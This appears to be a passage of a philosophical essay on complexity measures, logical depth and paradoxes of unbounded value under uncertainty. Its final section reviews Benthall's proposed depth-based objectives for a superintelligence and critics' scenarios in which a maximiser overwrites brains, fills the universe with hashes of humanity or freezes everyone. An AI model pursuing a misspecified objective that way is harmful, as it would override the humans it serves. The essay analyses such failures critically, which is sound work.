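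*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines the scale of a behaviour as the number of components that take part in it. The profile's value at scale *k*, *C*(*k*), is the total information that applies to at least *k* components. For example, if three lamps are each equally likely to be on or off, each carries one bit.

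If the three lamps are independent, describing them takes three bits, each about only one lamp, so the profile is (3, 0, 0). If the second lamp always matches the first, two bits describe all three lamps, and one of those bits applies to two lamps, so the profile is (2, 1, 0). If all three lamps always match, one bit describes them all, so the profile is (1, 1, 1).

Each profile adds up to 3, and the formulas for any three components show why. Let *S* be the sum of the components' separate Shannon entropies, *P* the sum of the entropies of the three possible pairs, and *W* the entropy of all three components together. Then

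*C*(1) = *W*

*C*(2) = *P* − 2*W*

*C*(3) = *S* − *P* + *W*.

Adding the three lines leaves only *S*. This is the sum rule. For any number of components, the values of the profile add up to the sum of the components' separate entropies, however the components depend on each other.

It follows that, with fixed components, complexity cannot rise at every scale at once. Vidal and Delahaye ask which action "preserves and augments complexity at all levels". If complexity meant information, no action could do this without changing the components.

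A maximiser would therefore have to weight the scales. One could multiply the three values of each profile by chosen weights and add up the results:

| Weights on scales 1, 2 and 3 | Independent lamps | Two copied | All copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Equal weights make every arrangement equally good. With unequal weights, any of the three arrangements can come out best.

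In *From Big Data To Important Information*, Bar-Yam (2016) argues that the largest-scale information is the most important for acting on a system. For example, almost nothing that happens on Earth matters for predicting its orbit. This is sensible advice about what to find out, but it would be a strange theory of value, because weighting the largest scales most heavily would tend to favour a stock-market panic over an ordinary day's trading. Allen and colleagues give such a panic as an example of large-scale behaviour, since many investors do the same thing at once.

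Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a hierarchy of seven people in which three one-unit variables represent each person's behaviour. If everybody follows the leader in everything, the profile is 3 at every scale from one to seven. If the subordinates have some autonomy, the profile is higher at small scales and lower at large ones, but the total is still 21. It is hard to say which is better without knowing what the seven people are trying to do.

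Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use the profile in roughly this way. They prove that a system must be at least as complex as its environment at each scale to respond differently to every situation that requires a different response. For example, two rooms that need heat at unrelated times require thermostats that can switch on independently. A uniform national school policy will fail towns with different needs, but letting each city set its own international trade policy would be equally unwise. The task determines how much complexity the system needs at each scale.

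### How far the sum rule reaches

The trade-off applies to rearranging components, not to adding them. Adding a fourth lamp raises the total to 4. Two separate groups of three matching lamps have the profile (2, 2, 2), which is higher at every scale than the profile of one group. Replacing the lamps with ones that have four equally likely brightness levels would double the total. A growing world can therefore become more complex at all scales as long as it has material to grow.

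The exact form of the rule is also partly a matter of definition. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam require a profile to obey it, but say this requirement could be relaxed. They expect some trade-off to remain, because components can't act together on a large scale without giving up some independence.

Profiles that obey the rule can still differ. Suppose that the number of lit lamps among three is always even. Any two lamps are then independent, but together they determine the third. Allen and colleagues' formulas give (2, 2, −1), with a negative amount of information at the largest scale. *Computationally Tractable Pairwise Complexity Profile* (Bar-Yam, Harmon and Bar-Yam, 2012) uses only the relations between pairs, which makes the calculation much faster but gives (3, 0, 0), the same as for independent lamps. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam split the system into smaller and smaller parts and measure how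 much information the parts share at each split. Their method gives (2, 1, 0), as if one lamp copied another. All three profiles add up to 3, but they assign 2, 0 and 1 bits to scale 2, so anyone who weights scales has to choose a profile first.

The sum rule applies to information, not logical depth, and this is its most important limit for Vidal and Delahaye. Allen and colleagues accept any measure on which a part never scores higher than the whole, and the whole never scores higher than the sum of its parts minus any overlap. Depth fails the second condition because two shallow strings can form a deep pair. The sum rule therefore does not settle whether greater depth at one scale requires less depth at another.

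### Cream in coffee

A world's complexity also changes over time. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, a 2011 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes up the physicist Sean Carroll's question of why complexity seems to rise and then fall, while entropy in a closed system tends to keep rising until it reaches its maximum. Cream floating on black coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but intricate tendrils form in between. The universe seems to be following the same course. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, now contains galaxies and brains, and will probably end as a thin soup of particles.

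Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated cream mixing into coffee on a square grid. The cream started in the top half and the coffee in the bottom half, and each step swapped one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. To estimate what they call apparent complexity, they blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and measured the size of the result after compressing it with ordinary software. This size grew and then shrank, while the compressed size of the unblurred picture, their estimate of entropy, increased.

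They also ran a version in which cream particles moved independently and any number could share a cell. Complexity seemed to rise and fall there too, but they suspected the measurement was at fault, because cells near the border between two categories could flicker from one to the other. When they used seven categories and evened out small differences within each row, the rise largely disappeared for the independent particles but not for the original ones. They then proved that independent particles never produce much complexity, because with high probability the blurred picture can be worked out from the width of the grid, *n*, and the number of steps, *t*. Describing it therefore takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* + log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits.

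For the original version, there were simulations but no proof. The simulations estimated complexity by the size of a compressed file, which is only an upper limit, so they are good evidence that the blurred picture is simple at the end but weaker evidence that it is complex in the middle.

The highest measured complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid. In this flat model, a cup twice as wide and twice as tall holds four times as much coffee but reaches only twice the peak complexity. If the complexities of separate cups add, four small cups would together reach about twice the peak of the large one. Maximising peak complexity would then mean dividing the coffee among very small cups.

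Logical depth may behave differently. Aaronson sees no reason why it should become large in the coffee cup, because a fast program, given the outlines of the tendrils, can fill in the rest. Bennett thinks that depth does rise and fall in the cellular automaton he describes, but over a far longer time. It increases while the pattern contains evidence of a long history, and falls when that evidence becomes too faint to distinguish the pattern from noise. A system such as the Earth, which has an outside source of energy, could keep getting deeper for as long as the supply lasted, up to an enormous limit. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Carroll passes on a suggestion from Raissa D'Souza, who studies complex networks, that complexity can also grow, crash and grow again.

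An instruction to increase complexity therefore needs a date, or a way to combine dates. Suppose one civilisation's complexity in three successive centuries is 1, 9 and 1, and another's is 4, 4 and 4. The first has the higher peak, but the second has more complexity at the end and a higher total, 12 against 11. If the universe ends in a uniform state, a very late date would be useless for comparing choices, because they would all lead to the same score.

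Adding up complexity over time treats time differently from space, although it seems the most natural answer. If the depth of the whole is measured at each date, a library that survives unchanged for another century adds its full depth to the total again, while an identical library next door adds almost nothing. Treating the world's entire history as a single object and measuring its depth once would be consistent, but then mere survival would add almost nothing either, and preserving things would matter mainly for what they helped to produce later.

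### Where a history starts

Vidal and Delahaye say that the question of when an object's history begins applies to emergy as well as to their own theory, because one could count all the solar energy that went into the object since the birth of the solar system.

When the count starts affects how much individual differences matter. Suppose that the history shared by all human beings took 1,000 units of computing, and that Ann's own development added 10 and Ben's added 20. If the count starts at birth, Ben is worth twice as much as Ann. If it starts at the origin of life, Ann is worth 1,010 and Ben 1,020, a difference of about 1%. An early start therefore makes human lives almost equal in value, as Vidal and Delahaye would like. But it may also make a beer-can top worth almost as much as Ann or Ben, because the top is also evidence of the long evolution that produced people who make beer cans.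 Starting later widens the gap in value between people and the can top, but also the gap between a genius and everyone else.

The choice of starting date can also reverse a decision. Suppose that a government can either educate Ann, which adds 100 units to her own development, or help to bring about a third person, whose own development adds 10. Under the sum, education adds more if counting starts at birth (100 against 10), but the new person adds more if it starts at the origin of life (1,010 against 100), because the 1,000 units of shared history are counted again for each person. Under the depth of the whole, education adds 100 and the new person adds 10 with either starting date, because the shared history is counted only once.

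Taken literally, logical depth needs no starting date, unlike emergy, which adds up the energy actually used and so has to start counting at some point. Logical depth measures the time needed to compute an object's present state from a short description, regardless of the object's actual history. Bennett contrasts it with thermodynamic depth, which does depend on that history and can be large for an igneous rock that is logically shallow. Vidal and Delahaye could therefore avoid choosing a starting date by keeping to the definition, but computing everything from scratch has much the same effect as choosing an early date, including the problem with the beer can.

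Bennett's essay on self-organising systems also defines depth relative to another object. An object *y* is deep relative to *x* if every nearly shortest program that computes *y* from *x* is slow. Depth can therefore be measured from a later starting point, but somebody has to choose *x*. To measure Ann's depth, one could start from a fertilised egg, the human genome or the whole of present civilisation. Relative to present civilisation, even the only manuscript of a great novel has almost no depth, because civilisation already contains it.

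## Mathematical results on unbounded value under uncertainty

Once someone has chosen a quantity, a way to combine its parts and a date at which to measure it, they can rank any two outcomes. In practice, they rarely know which outcome an action will produce. For ordinary gambles, they can compare expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. When value is unbounded, this method fails for some gambles, and several principles that seem indisputable conflict with each other.

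### A gamble better than anything it can pay

In the St Petersburg prospect, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip *n*, the gamble pays 2<sup>*n*</sup> units of the good, say happy lives. It therefore pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

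which has no finite total.

An infinite sum isn't yet a contradiction, since the usual rule may simply not cover this case. But we can still compare the gamble with sure amounts by using a shortened version that pays nothing if the coin hasn't landed heads within *n* flips. The shortened version has finitely many outcomes and an expected value of *n*, so under the usual rule it is as good as *n* units for certain. The full gamble pays the same whenever the shortened one pays anything, and pays something in the remaining cases, so it is better than the shortened one and therefore better than *n* units for certain, whatever *n* is.

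Yet every possible outcome of the gamble is a finite number of lives, so each is worth less than the gamble itself was. If the first heads comes on the twentieth flip, the gamble yields 1,048,576 lives, and its holder would still prefer a new gamble of the same kind to that result.

This makes it easy to lose value for nothing. Suppose you can have ticket A or ticket B, which depend on separate coins, and A gives one extra unit whatever happens. You choose A because it is clearly better, then learn how much it gives. Whatever the number is, B is now worth more to you than that number plus 100, so you would give up 100 units to swap. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, calls this "shocking", since you can predict the swap before learning anything about the coins. You end up with B minus 100 units. Your plan is dominated, meaning that another available plan, taking B at the start, leaves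 you better off however the coins land.

Thinking ahead doesn't reliably help. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe a person who holds one ticket and knows that a stranger is coming to reveal what it pays and offer her a different ticket for $100. She foresees that she would accept. But she now prefers her own ticket minus $50 to the other ticket minus $100, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. This plan is also dominated, because she would have been $50 better off listening to the stranger and keeping her ticket. She could resolve in advance never to swap, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for every choice after the first.

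### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is the axiom that if you would prefer B to A whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer B to A before you learn the answer. It covers questions with finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with an infinite list of possible answers, each with positive probability. Their Countable Sure Thing Principle requires that if B is at least as good as A given every answer, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one answer, then it is strictly better overall.

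This principle fails for two St Petersburg tickets on separate coins. Given any result for either ticket, the other is better, so the principle would require each ticket to be better than the other.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the strangeness of infinity is no reason to restrict Savage's principle to finite cases, because the arguments for it don't depend on how many possible answers a question has. People who violate either the finite or the countable version choose dominated plans, pay to avoid information and refuse the advice of a better-informed friend who shares their values. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also common, such as what you will see when you look out of the window.

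This is a good argument, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. Someone might prefer a dollar to nothing but give it up for a one-in-a-million chance of a long enough life, or for a one-in-a-billion chance of a longer one, and so on for every probability. These preferences look sensible, yet they are enough to construct a St Petersburg prospect out of years of life. Russell and Isaacs admit that they are "not sure what to think".

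### A proof without expected values

The contradiction doesn't require expected values, or even that value is a number. It needs an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. Amounts of 1, 3, 9 and 27 units will do for illustration. An outcome worth 3 is more than twice as good as one worth 1 if an even chance of 3 or nothing is better than 1 for certain. The assumptions are these:

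- The ranking covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.
- Only outcomes and their probabilities matter, so two descriptions that give every outcome the same probability describe the same gamble.
- No two gambles are each better than the other, which also means that no gamble is better than itself.
- The sequence never ends, each outcome is more than twice as good as the last, and an even chance of the first is better than nothing.
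- Replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

A gamble G yields 0 units with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. A second gamble improves every outcome of G by replacing 0 with an even chance of 1 or 0, 1 with an even chance of 3 or 0, 3 with an even chance of 9 or 0, and so on. By the last assumption, the second gamble is better than G.

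But the new gamble pays 1 unit with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 units with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, 9 units with probability 1/16, and so on. It pays nothing with the remaining probability of 1/2. This is G again, so G is better than itself. The proof does not assume that the ranking is transitive or can compare every pair of gambles.

For welfare, where suffering counts as negative, a contradiction follows from the weaker assumption that a gamble made entirely of good parts is good and one made entirely of bad parts is bad. Take a gamble that pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair these terms from the start, every pair sums to a negative number, so the gamble is worse than nothing. If we set the first term aside and pair the rest, the first term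 and every pair are positive, so the gamble is better than nothing.

### Fifty thousand small risks

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show the drawbacks of the natural conclusion that value must have a ceiling. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with a probability below one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

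Each trade looks like an improvement, but the sequence as a whole looks like a disaster. There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness:** for any good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, that probability of some greater finite good is better than having the original for certain.
- **Timidity:** at some point a payoff is so good that no larger one, however enormous, would justify even a slight fall in its probability.
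- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

A single-quantity objective that gives every gamble one number can't use the last response, rejecting transitivity, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. If it ranks gambles by expected value, it is reckless when value has no upper limit and timid when it has one. Something close to recklessness already appears in practical arguments. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023), which calls recklessness "fanaticism", cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of losing humanity's long-term future by one in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly.

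Timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives could be exchanged for a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Each further step multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 steps in total, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. Someone who thinks this is no better than the original 10% chance must reject at least one step, although the only downside of each step is a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer life.

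A theory that limits how bad things can get looks even worse. Suppose a coin toss will make ten billion people suffer for a year on heads, which is already close to the limit, and give one person an enjoyable day on tails. The theory would accept raising the number of people suffering on heads to 10<sup>80</sup> in exchange for a second enjoyable day on tails.

Another option is to keep value unbounded and ignore probabilities below some small threshold. But then saving 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas also show that transforming the probabilities to give bad outcomes more weight, as some theories of risk do, leaves a theory reckless unless value is also bounded.

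Recklessness also has problems. Anyone who accepts it can construct a version of the St Petersburg prospect by choosing each prize so that a 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. If an infinite payoff is better than any finite one, a reckless agent will also prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good.

### How distant lives change a choice

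A bounded objective often makes the right choice depend on people nobody can affect. Let *N* be the total number of happy lives, and let their value be *N*/(*N* + *K*), which rises towards 1 without reaching it and equals one half when *N* = *K*. Suppose *K* is 1,000 and we can either create 1,000 happy lives for certain or take a 40% chance of creating 9,000. The table gives the expected value of each option for different numbers of happy people in a distant galaxy.

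| Distant happy lives | 1,000 lives for certain | 40% chance of 9,000 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.360 | certain |
| 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.664 | certain |
| 9,000 | 0.909 | 0.919 | gamble |

The gamble becomes better once there are about 1,080 distant lives. If nobody else exists, the first thousand lives bring most of the available value, so it makes sense to secure them. When many people already exist, all the possible totals lie on a flatter and straighter part of the curve, so the gamble is better because its expected number of lives is larger.

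This violates separability, because we would have to count the distant people before deciding, even though nothing we do affects them. The same problem arises for people who lived long ago. Philosophers have raised it as an objection to theories that maximise average welfare, since it would be odd if a decision about having children depended on research into ancient Egypt.

Some bounded functions do not behave this way. Russell gives the example of −2<sup>−*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of happy lives. Adding *b* distant lives multiplies every value by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. The same is true of 1 − 2<sup>−*q*</sup>, the bounded formula for the value of *q* units of a good, which differs only by a constant. But these functions are bounded only above. If lives full of suffering count as negative values of *n*, Russell's formula gives ten such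 lives a value of −1,024 and twenty a value of about −1,000,000. The theory is then fanatical about bad outcomes, though not about good ones.

Even these functions fail when the number of distant people is uncertain and linked to the local gamble. Beckstead and Thomas describe cases with the following structure:

| Lives created | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 5,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
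| Small project | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Considered alone, the large project is clearly better, because it has ten times the chance of creating a hundred times as many lives. With *K* still at 1,000, its expected value is about 0.100 and that of the small project is about 0.010. Including the distant galaxy, whose people exist in exactly the cases where the large project would succeed, reverses the ranking, even though the small project does not affect those people. Choosing the large project still gives a 10% chance of a value near 1, but choosing the small project now leaves an 11% chance of at least 50,000 lives, which is worth about 0.108. Using 1 − 2<sup>−*N*/1,000</sup> instead gives nearly the same figures and the same reversal.

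### Unbounded totals fail separability too

An unbounded total can ignore distant people when gambles have only finitely many possible outcomes, because those people add the same amount to both sides of a comparison. Beckstead and Thomas use this advantage as an argument for recklessness. Russell shows that it disappears once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

Let W be a St Petersburg prospect that pays in happy lives. Prospect X pays 1 if an extra coin lands heads and 2W − 1 if it lands tails. Prospect Y swaps these two payoffs, using the same coin.

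| Extra coin | First heads in W | W | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads | flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Heads | flip 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Tails | flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails | flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tails | flip 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

X yields 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 lives with probability 1/4, 7 lives with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome is one life fewer than the equally probable outcome of W, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason.

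Suppose that W takes place here and a copy of it, with the same results, takes place in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing the local W with X makes things worse, and so does replacing the distant W with Y. So W + W is better than X + Y. But the last column, X + Y, is twice the W column in every row, so the two combinations always produce the same number of lives.

The step from the probabilities to "W is better than X" relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that very few decision theorists reject. Under it, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. So if only the number of happy lives matters, stochastic dominance and separability can't both hold, whether value is bounded or not.

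If separability is restricted to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, it is consistent with stochastic dominance, and for happy lives the two together imply fanaticism. But the reason for believing separability was that distant events we can't affect are irrelevant, and this reason seems just as good when those events have infinitely many possible outcomes.

Another approach is to give each region of space its own ceiling on value and add up the regional values. Separability then holds fully, and fanaticism is false. But once a region reaches its ceiling, no number of extra lives there would make up for a large loss elsewhere. Moving people between regions would also change the value of the world, even if the number of people stayed the same. This is incompatible with a single-quantity objective, under which worlds with the same amount of the quantity must be equally good.

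The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has a further argument for fanaticism, which Russell generalises. Suppose we are very unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that this uncertainty can force someone who rejects fanaticism to rank a risky option above a safe one, while knowing that the risky option would no longer be better whatever archaeologists discovered. This seems absurd, and the objection relies on the principle that if an option would not be better whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, it is not better now. But St Petersburg prospects violate this principle, and Russell proves that the principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. So the argument can't support fanaticism unless the principle is restricted.

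### Ruling out the troublesome gambles

All of this assumes somebody could face a St Petersburg prospect. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey thought nobody could, because anyone who offered one would be pretending to have unlimited funds.

Goodsell replies that nobody needs to guarantee the prizes. The probability of payment can fall as the prize grows, and the expected value will still be infinite unless that probability falls fast enough. For example, a gamble that pays 2<sup>*n*</sup> units with probability 2/3<sup>*n*</sup> has no upper limit on its prizes, but its expected value is only 4. If the probabilities fell this fast in every gamble we could face, unbounded value would cause no problem. Whether they do is a question about physics and evidence, and Goodsell thinks it optimistic to settle such questions by appeal to decision theory.

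The probabilities may not always fall fast enough. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers how long the future will last if it has the same risk of ending each year but we don't know what that risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. It has a 1/2 chance of being between 0.5% and 1%, which gives an expected future of at least 100 years. It has a 1/4 chance of being between 0.25% and 0.5%, which gives at least 200 years, and a 1/8 chance of being in the next band down, which gives at least 400. Each band adds at least 50 years to the total, and there are infinitely many bands, so the expected length is infinite. This has the same structure as the St Petersburg prospect, but it doesn't require a contrived gamble. Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined, so that comparing actions that affect it would require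 a stronger theory.

If we knew the universe's size and duration, physical limits would cap how much welfare or computation it could contain. If we are unsure of its size, the expected total is finite only if the probability of larger sizes falls quickly enough, and the required rate depends on the quantity. If welfare grows in proportion to the number of parts in the universe, *N*, its expected total is finite as long as the probability of each size falls somewhat faster than 1/*N*<sup>2</sup>. If physical systems could get close to Bennett's limit for logical depth, about 2<sup>*N*</sup> steps, the probability would have to fall faster than 1/2<sup>*N*</sup>, which is a much stricter condition. Organised complexity might therefore be more exposed to this problem than happiness.

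Other philosophers, including Martin Smith and Frank Hong, argue that anything you know has a probability of 1. On this view, if you know that a coin won't land heads a hundred times in a row, you can ignore any prizes that depend on such a run. Goodsell objects that you would surely know this better after seeing the coin land tails. The view also implies that you should bet everything on something you know, even if you would only win a chocolate bar.

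### Keeping value unbounded

Goodsell's defence of unbounded value begins with an implication of putting an upper limit on value. Suppose that *n* happy lives bring total value very close to the limit, and that a coin toss decides who exists. On heads, the world contains one person, who is happy. On tails, 100*n* babies are born, and all but *n* will die unless you save them. You can either give the lone person a chocolate bar if the coin lands heads or save all the babies if it lands tails. If value is bounded and *n* is large enough, you should choose the chocolate, which Goodsell calls "ridiculous". I would add that the same feature of bounded functions makes distant lives matter, though here it applies to lives we can save.

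Goodsell then asks which of the usual principles can be kept if value is unbounded. His theory keeps stochastic dominance, Savage's finite sure-thing principle, transitivity and the assumption that any two prospects are comparable, and it allows prospects with infinitely many outcomes. It gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. He proves that the remaining principles are consistent, so unbounded value doesn't rule out a coherent decision theory.

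Someone who follows the theory will still give something up to swap a known result for a new St Petersburg ticket. Goodsell also considers a principle much like separability for combined gambles, finds that it conflicts with the assumption that only probabilities and outcomes matter, and on balance keeps the assumption. Goodsell's axioms require some answer for every pair of prospects but don't always determine which, and Russell cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that nobody could write down a complete ranking of this kind.

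Ord tries to provide more guidance by giving infinite gambles exact values. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with many infinite and infinitely small ones. One infinite hyperreal is ω, which the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents. Ord adds up the contributions to a gamble's expected value as far as ω, rather than "to infinity". The St Petersburg prospect then has an expected value of log<sub>2</sub> ω, rounded down to a whole number. A half chance of the gamble is worth half as much, whereas in ordinary arithmetic both values are just infinite.

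The figure depends on how one does the sum. Ord goes through the possible amounts in order, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and most of them contribute nothing. Summing over coin flips instead gives ω, which is infinitely larger. The choice of unit also matters. If each happy life counts as two units, Ord's method gives a value two units short of double the original, although the gamble is the same.

Russell and Isaacs have a more basic objection to assigning the gamble any value of this kind. Suppose some outcome, real or ideal, were worth exactly as much as the gamble. If it is worth no more than some finite amount, the gamble is better. If it is worth more than every finite amount, it is better than the gamble, which always yields something finite. So no sure outcome, even an infinitely valuable one, is worth exactly as much as the gamble. Ord's numbers may still be useful for comparing gambles with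 each other, but someone who knows the result of their gamble would still give something up to swap it for another such gamble.

### When a contradiction follows

Russell and Isaacs consider gambles whose possible outcomes can be listed one by one. They assume that the ranking of these gambles is transitive, compares every pair and depends only on outcomes and their probabilities. Such a ranking can satisfy the countable principle if and only if it satisfies the finite version and contains no endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, or each at least twice as bad, relative to some fixed baseline.

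This condition is slightly weaker than requiring value to be an ordinary number below some ceiling. Someone might think that any chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, beats a certain trip to the park. The aquarium is then infinitely better, but the ranking is consistent because the sequence stops there. For an objective that gives each outcome one ordinary number and ranks finite gambles by expected value, adding the countable principle for all such gambles leads to a contradiction exactly when value is unbounded above or below.

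Separability leads to another contradiction if only the total number of happy lives matters, stochastic dominance holds, and the ranking covers the St Petersburg prospect and the variants built from it. Neither capping value nor giving up the countable principle avoids this contradiction. If the ranking covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, both contradictions disappear, and an objective that maximises the expected number of happy lives satisfies separability and the sure-thing principle. That objective is also reckless, and someone following it would accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades if he offered them in happy lives.

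## Thought experiments and surveys of moral judgement

An objective that gives coherent verdicts under uncertainty must also match considered moral judgements, and the usual test is a counterexample. Someone describes two outcomes, stipulates that one contains more of the quantity, and asks whether that outcome is better. If it seems clearly worse, either the objective or the judgement is mistaken.

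People comparing two real towns can disagree about which contains more welfare, so a surprising verdict may only reflect a bad estimate. A thought experiment rules out that explanation by stipulating the amounts. This is also why the cases are so strange, because in ordinary life the quantity usually comes with other things that people care about.

Some counterexamples show only that the measure is wrong. For example, random noise has high Kolmogorov complexity, but people who want a more complex world don't want more noise, so a better measure might solve the problem. Other counterexamples would remain even with a perfect measure, because they are objections to maximising itself. Defenders can revise the measure, accept the objective's verdict, or argue that the apparent harm has hidden benefits.

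### Heat, art and red cars

Many people think it is good to be made happy by a painting but disturbing to be made happy by a wire in the brain. One explanation, debated online in 2012, is that enjoying a painting involves complex stimuli and mental processes, while a wire and battery are simple. Common-sense morality would then rest on a rough sense of complexity.

Measuring badness by the complexity of the whole works well for huge numbers. If harms add up, a speck of dust in each of enough eyes is worse than one person's long torture. If badness depends on complexity, identical specks add almost nothing after the first, so the torture can be worse than any number of them. Heyman's joint information discounts repetition in much the same way. Both measures have the awkward implication that repeating an identical torture also adds almost nothing.

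The first objection was that heating people to the highest possible temperature would maximise their entropy. The idea's defender agreed, but replied that the intended notion gives a low score to both noise and simple repetition, though the mathematics for it might not exist yet. An encrypted copy of Shakespeare looks like noise, but the defender would count it as complex once somebody had explained what it was. The score therefore depends on what the observer knows as well as on the object.

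The second objection is harder to escape because it applies to any measure of complexity. People want their friends to be happy for specific reasons, and those reasons happen to be complex. Nobody hopes that a friend will be happy because the numbers of red and black cars on the way to work had a prime greatest common divisor. The defender answered that this calculation is very simple compared with the visual processing behind the enjoyment of art. But counting cars also takes visual processing, and the example only stood in for an arbitrary, complicated reason that would take pages to write out. For any measure, it should be possible to construct a reason for happiness that is as complex as a love of painting but interests no one.

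Another critic compared complexity to consistency. True beliefs are always consistent, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. Similarly, what people value may turn out to be complex without complexity being the reason they value it.

### Benthall's three formulas

Benthall (2014), in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, tried to deal with specific values by including humanity in the formula. He wanted an objective that an all-powerful machine could maximise without ending human history. Let *D*(*u*) be the logical depth of a description of the universe, and let *D*(*u*/*h*) be its depth relative to *h*, a description of humanity. *D*(*u*/*h*) is the computing time still needed by someone who already has *h*.

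Benthall first proposed maximising *D*(*u*/*h*) ÷ *D*(*u*). Critics replied that the machine might overwrite human brains with fast puzzle-solvers, or force people to act as cogs in a giant computer. He then added *D*(*h*) to the numerator, but soon agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formulas. His next attempt, in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, was

*g*(*u*) = *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*).

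To illustrate what changed with made-up figures, suppose that *D*(*h*) is 60 and compare three futures: one in which human history continues, one of crystals and self-copying machines with no trace of humanity, and one in which the universe is nearly blank.

| Future | *D*(*u*) | *D*(*u*/*h*) | First ratio | Second ratio | *g*(*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 1 | 60 |
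| Crystals and machines | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Nearly blank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 61 | 0 |

Both ratios rank the human future last, but subtraction ranks it first because *g* measures how much computing time a description of humanity saves. The description saves no time if the machine has erased every trace of us.

One critic answered that a machine maximising *g* would repeatedly hash *h* and fill the universe with the result. Hashing scrambles data into a string that looks random, and repeating it many times makes the result slow to compute. Anyone could calculate this universe from *h*, but they would have to work out *h* first if they didn't have it. The universe would therefore score well even though nobody was alive in it.

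Benthall replied that the output might be random, and therefore shallow, and that tiling the universe with a single hash would limit its depth. This is right about the simplest version, because an ordinary hash is only a few hundred bits long, so a quick program can quote it and print copies. But the machine could stretch *h* into a string longer than the shortest description of *h*. A program that quoted that string would be compressible, so Bennett's definition would exclude it, and the fastest remaining program would presumably have to obtain *h* first and then stretch it. In this form the objection seems to succeed.

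Another critic imagined a machine that put everyone in stasis and then superheated the moon to raise entropy. Benthall answered, correctly, that entropy isn't depth, so the hot moon would add no depth. But he conceded that the machine could freeze humanity and surround it with "fractal grey goo", an intricate mass of self-copying machines. He estimated that *D*(*u*/*h*) would then be about *D*(*u*) − *D*(*h*), so *g* would be about *D*(*h*).

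That is roughly the highest score available, because *g* can't be much more than *D*(*h*). One way to compute any universe *u* is to compute *h* and continue from there, so *D*(*u*) can't be much more than *D*(*h*) + *D*(*u*/*h*). In the table, the human future scores 60, the maximum. Freezing everyone and building nothing would also score about 60, because the frozen world is deep and *h* describes it almost completely.

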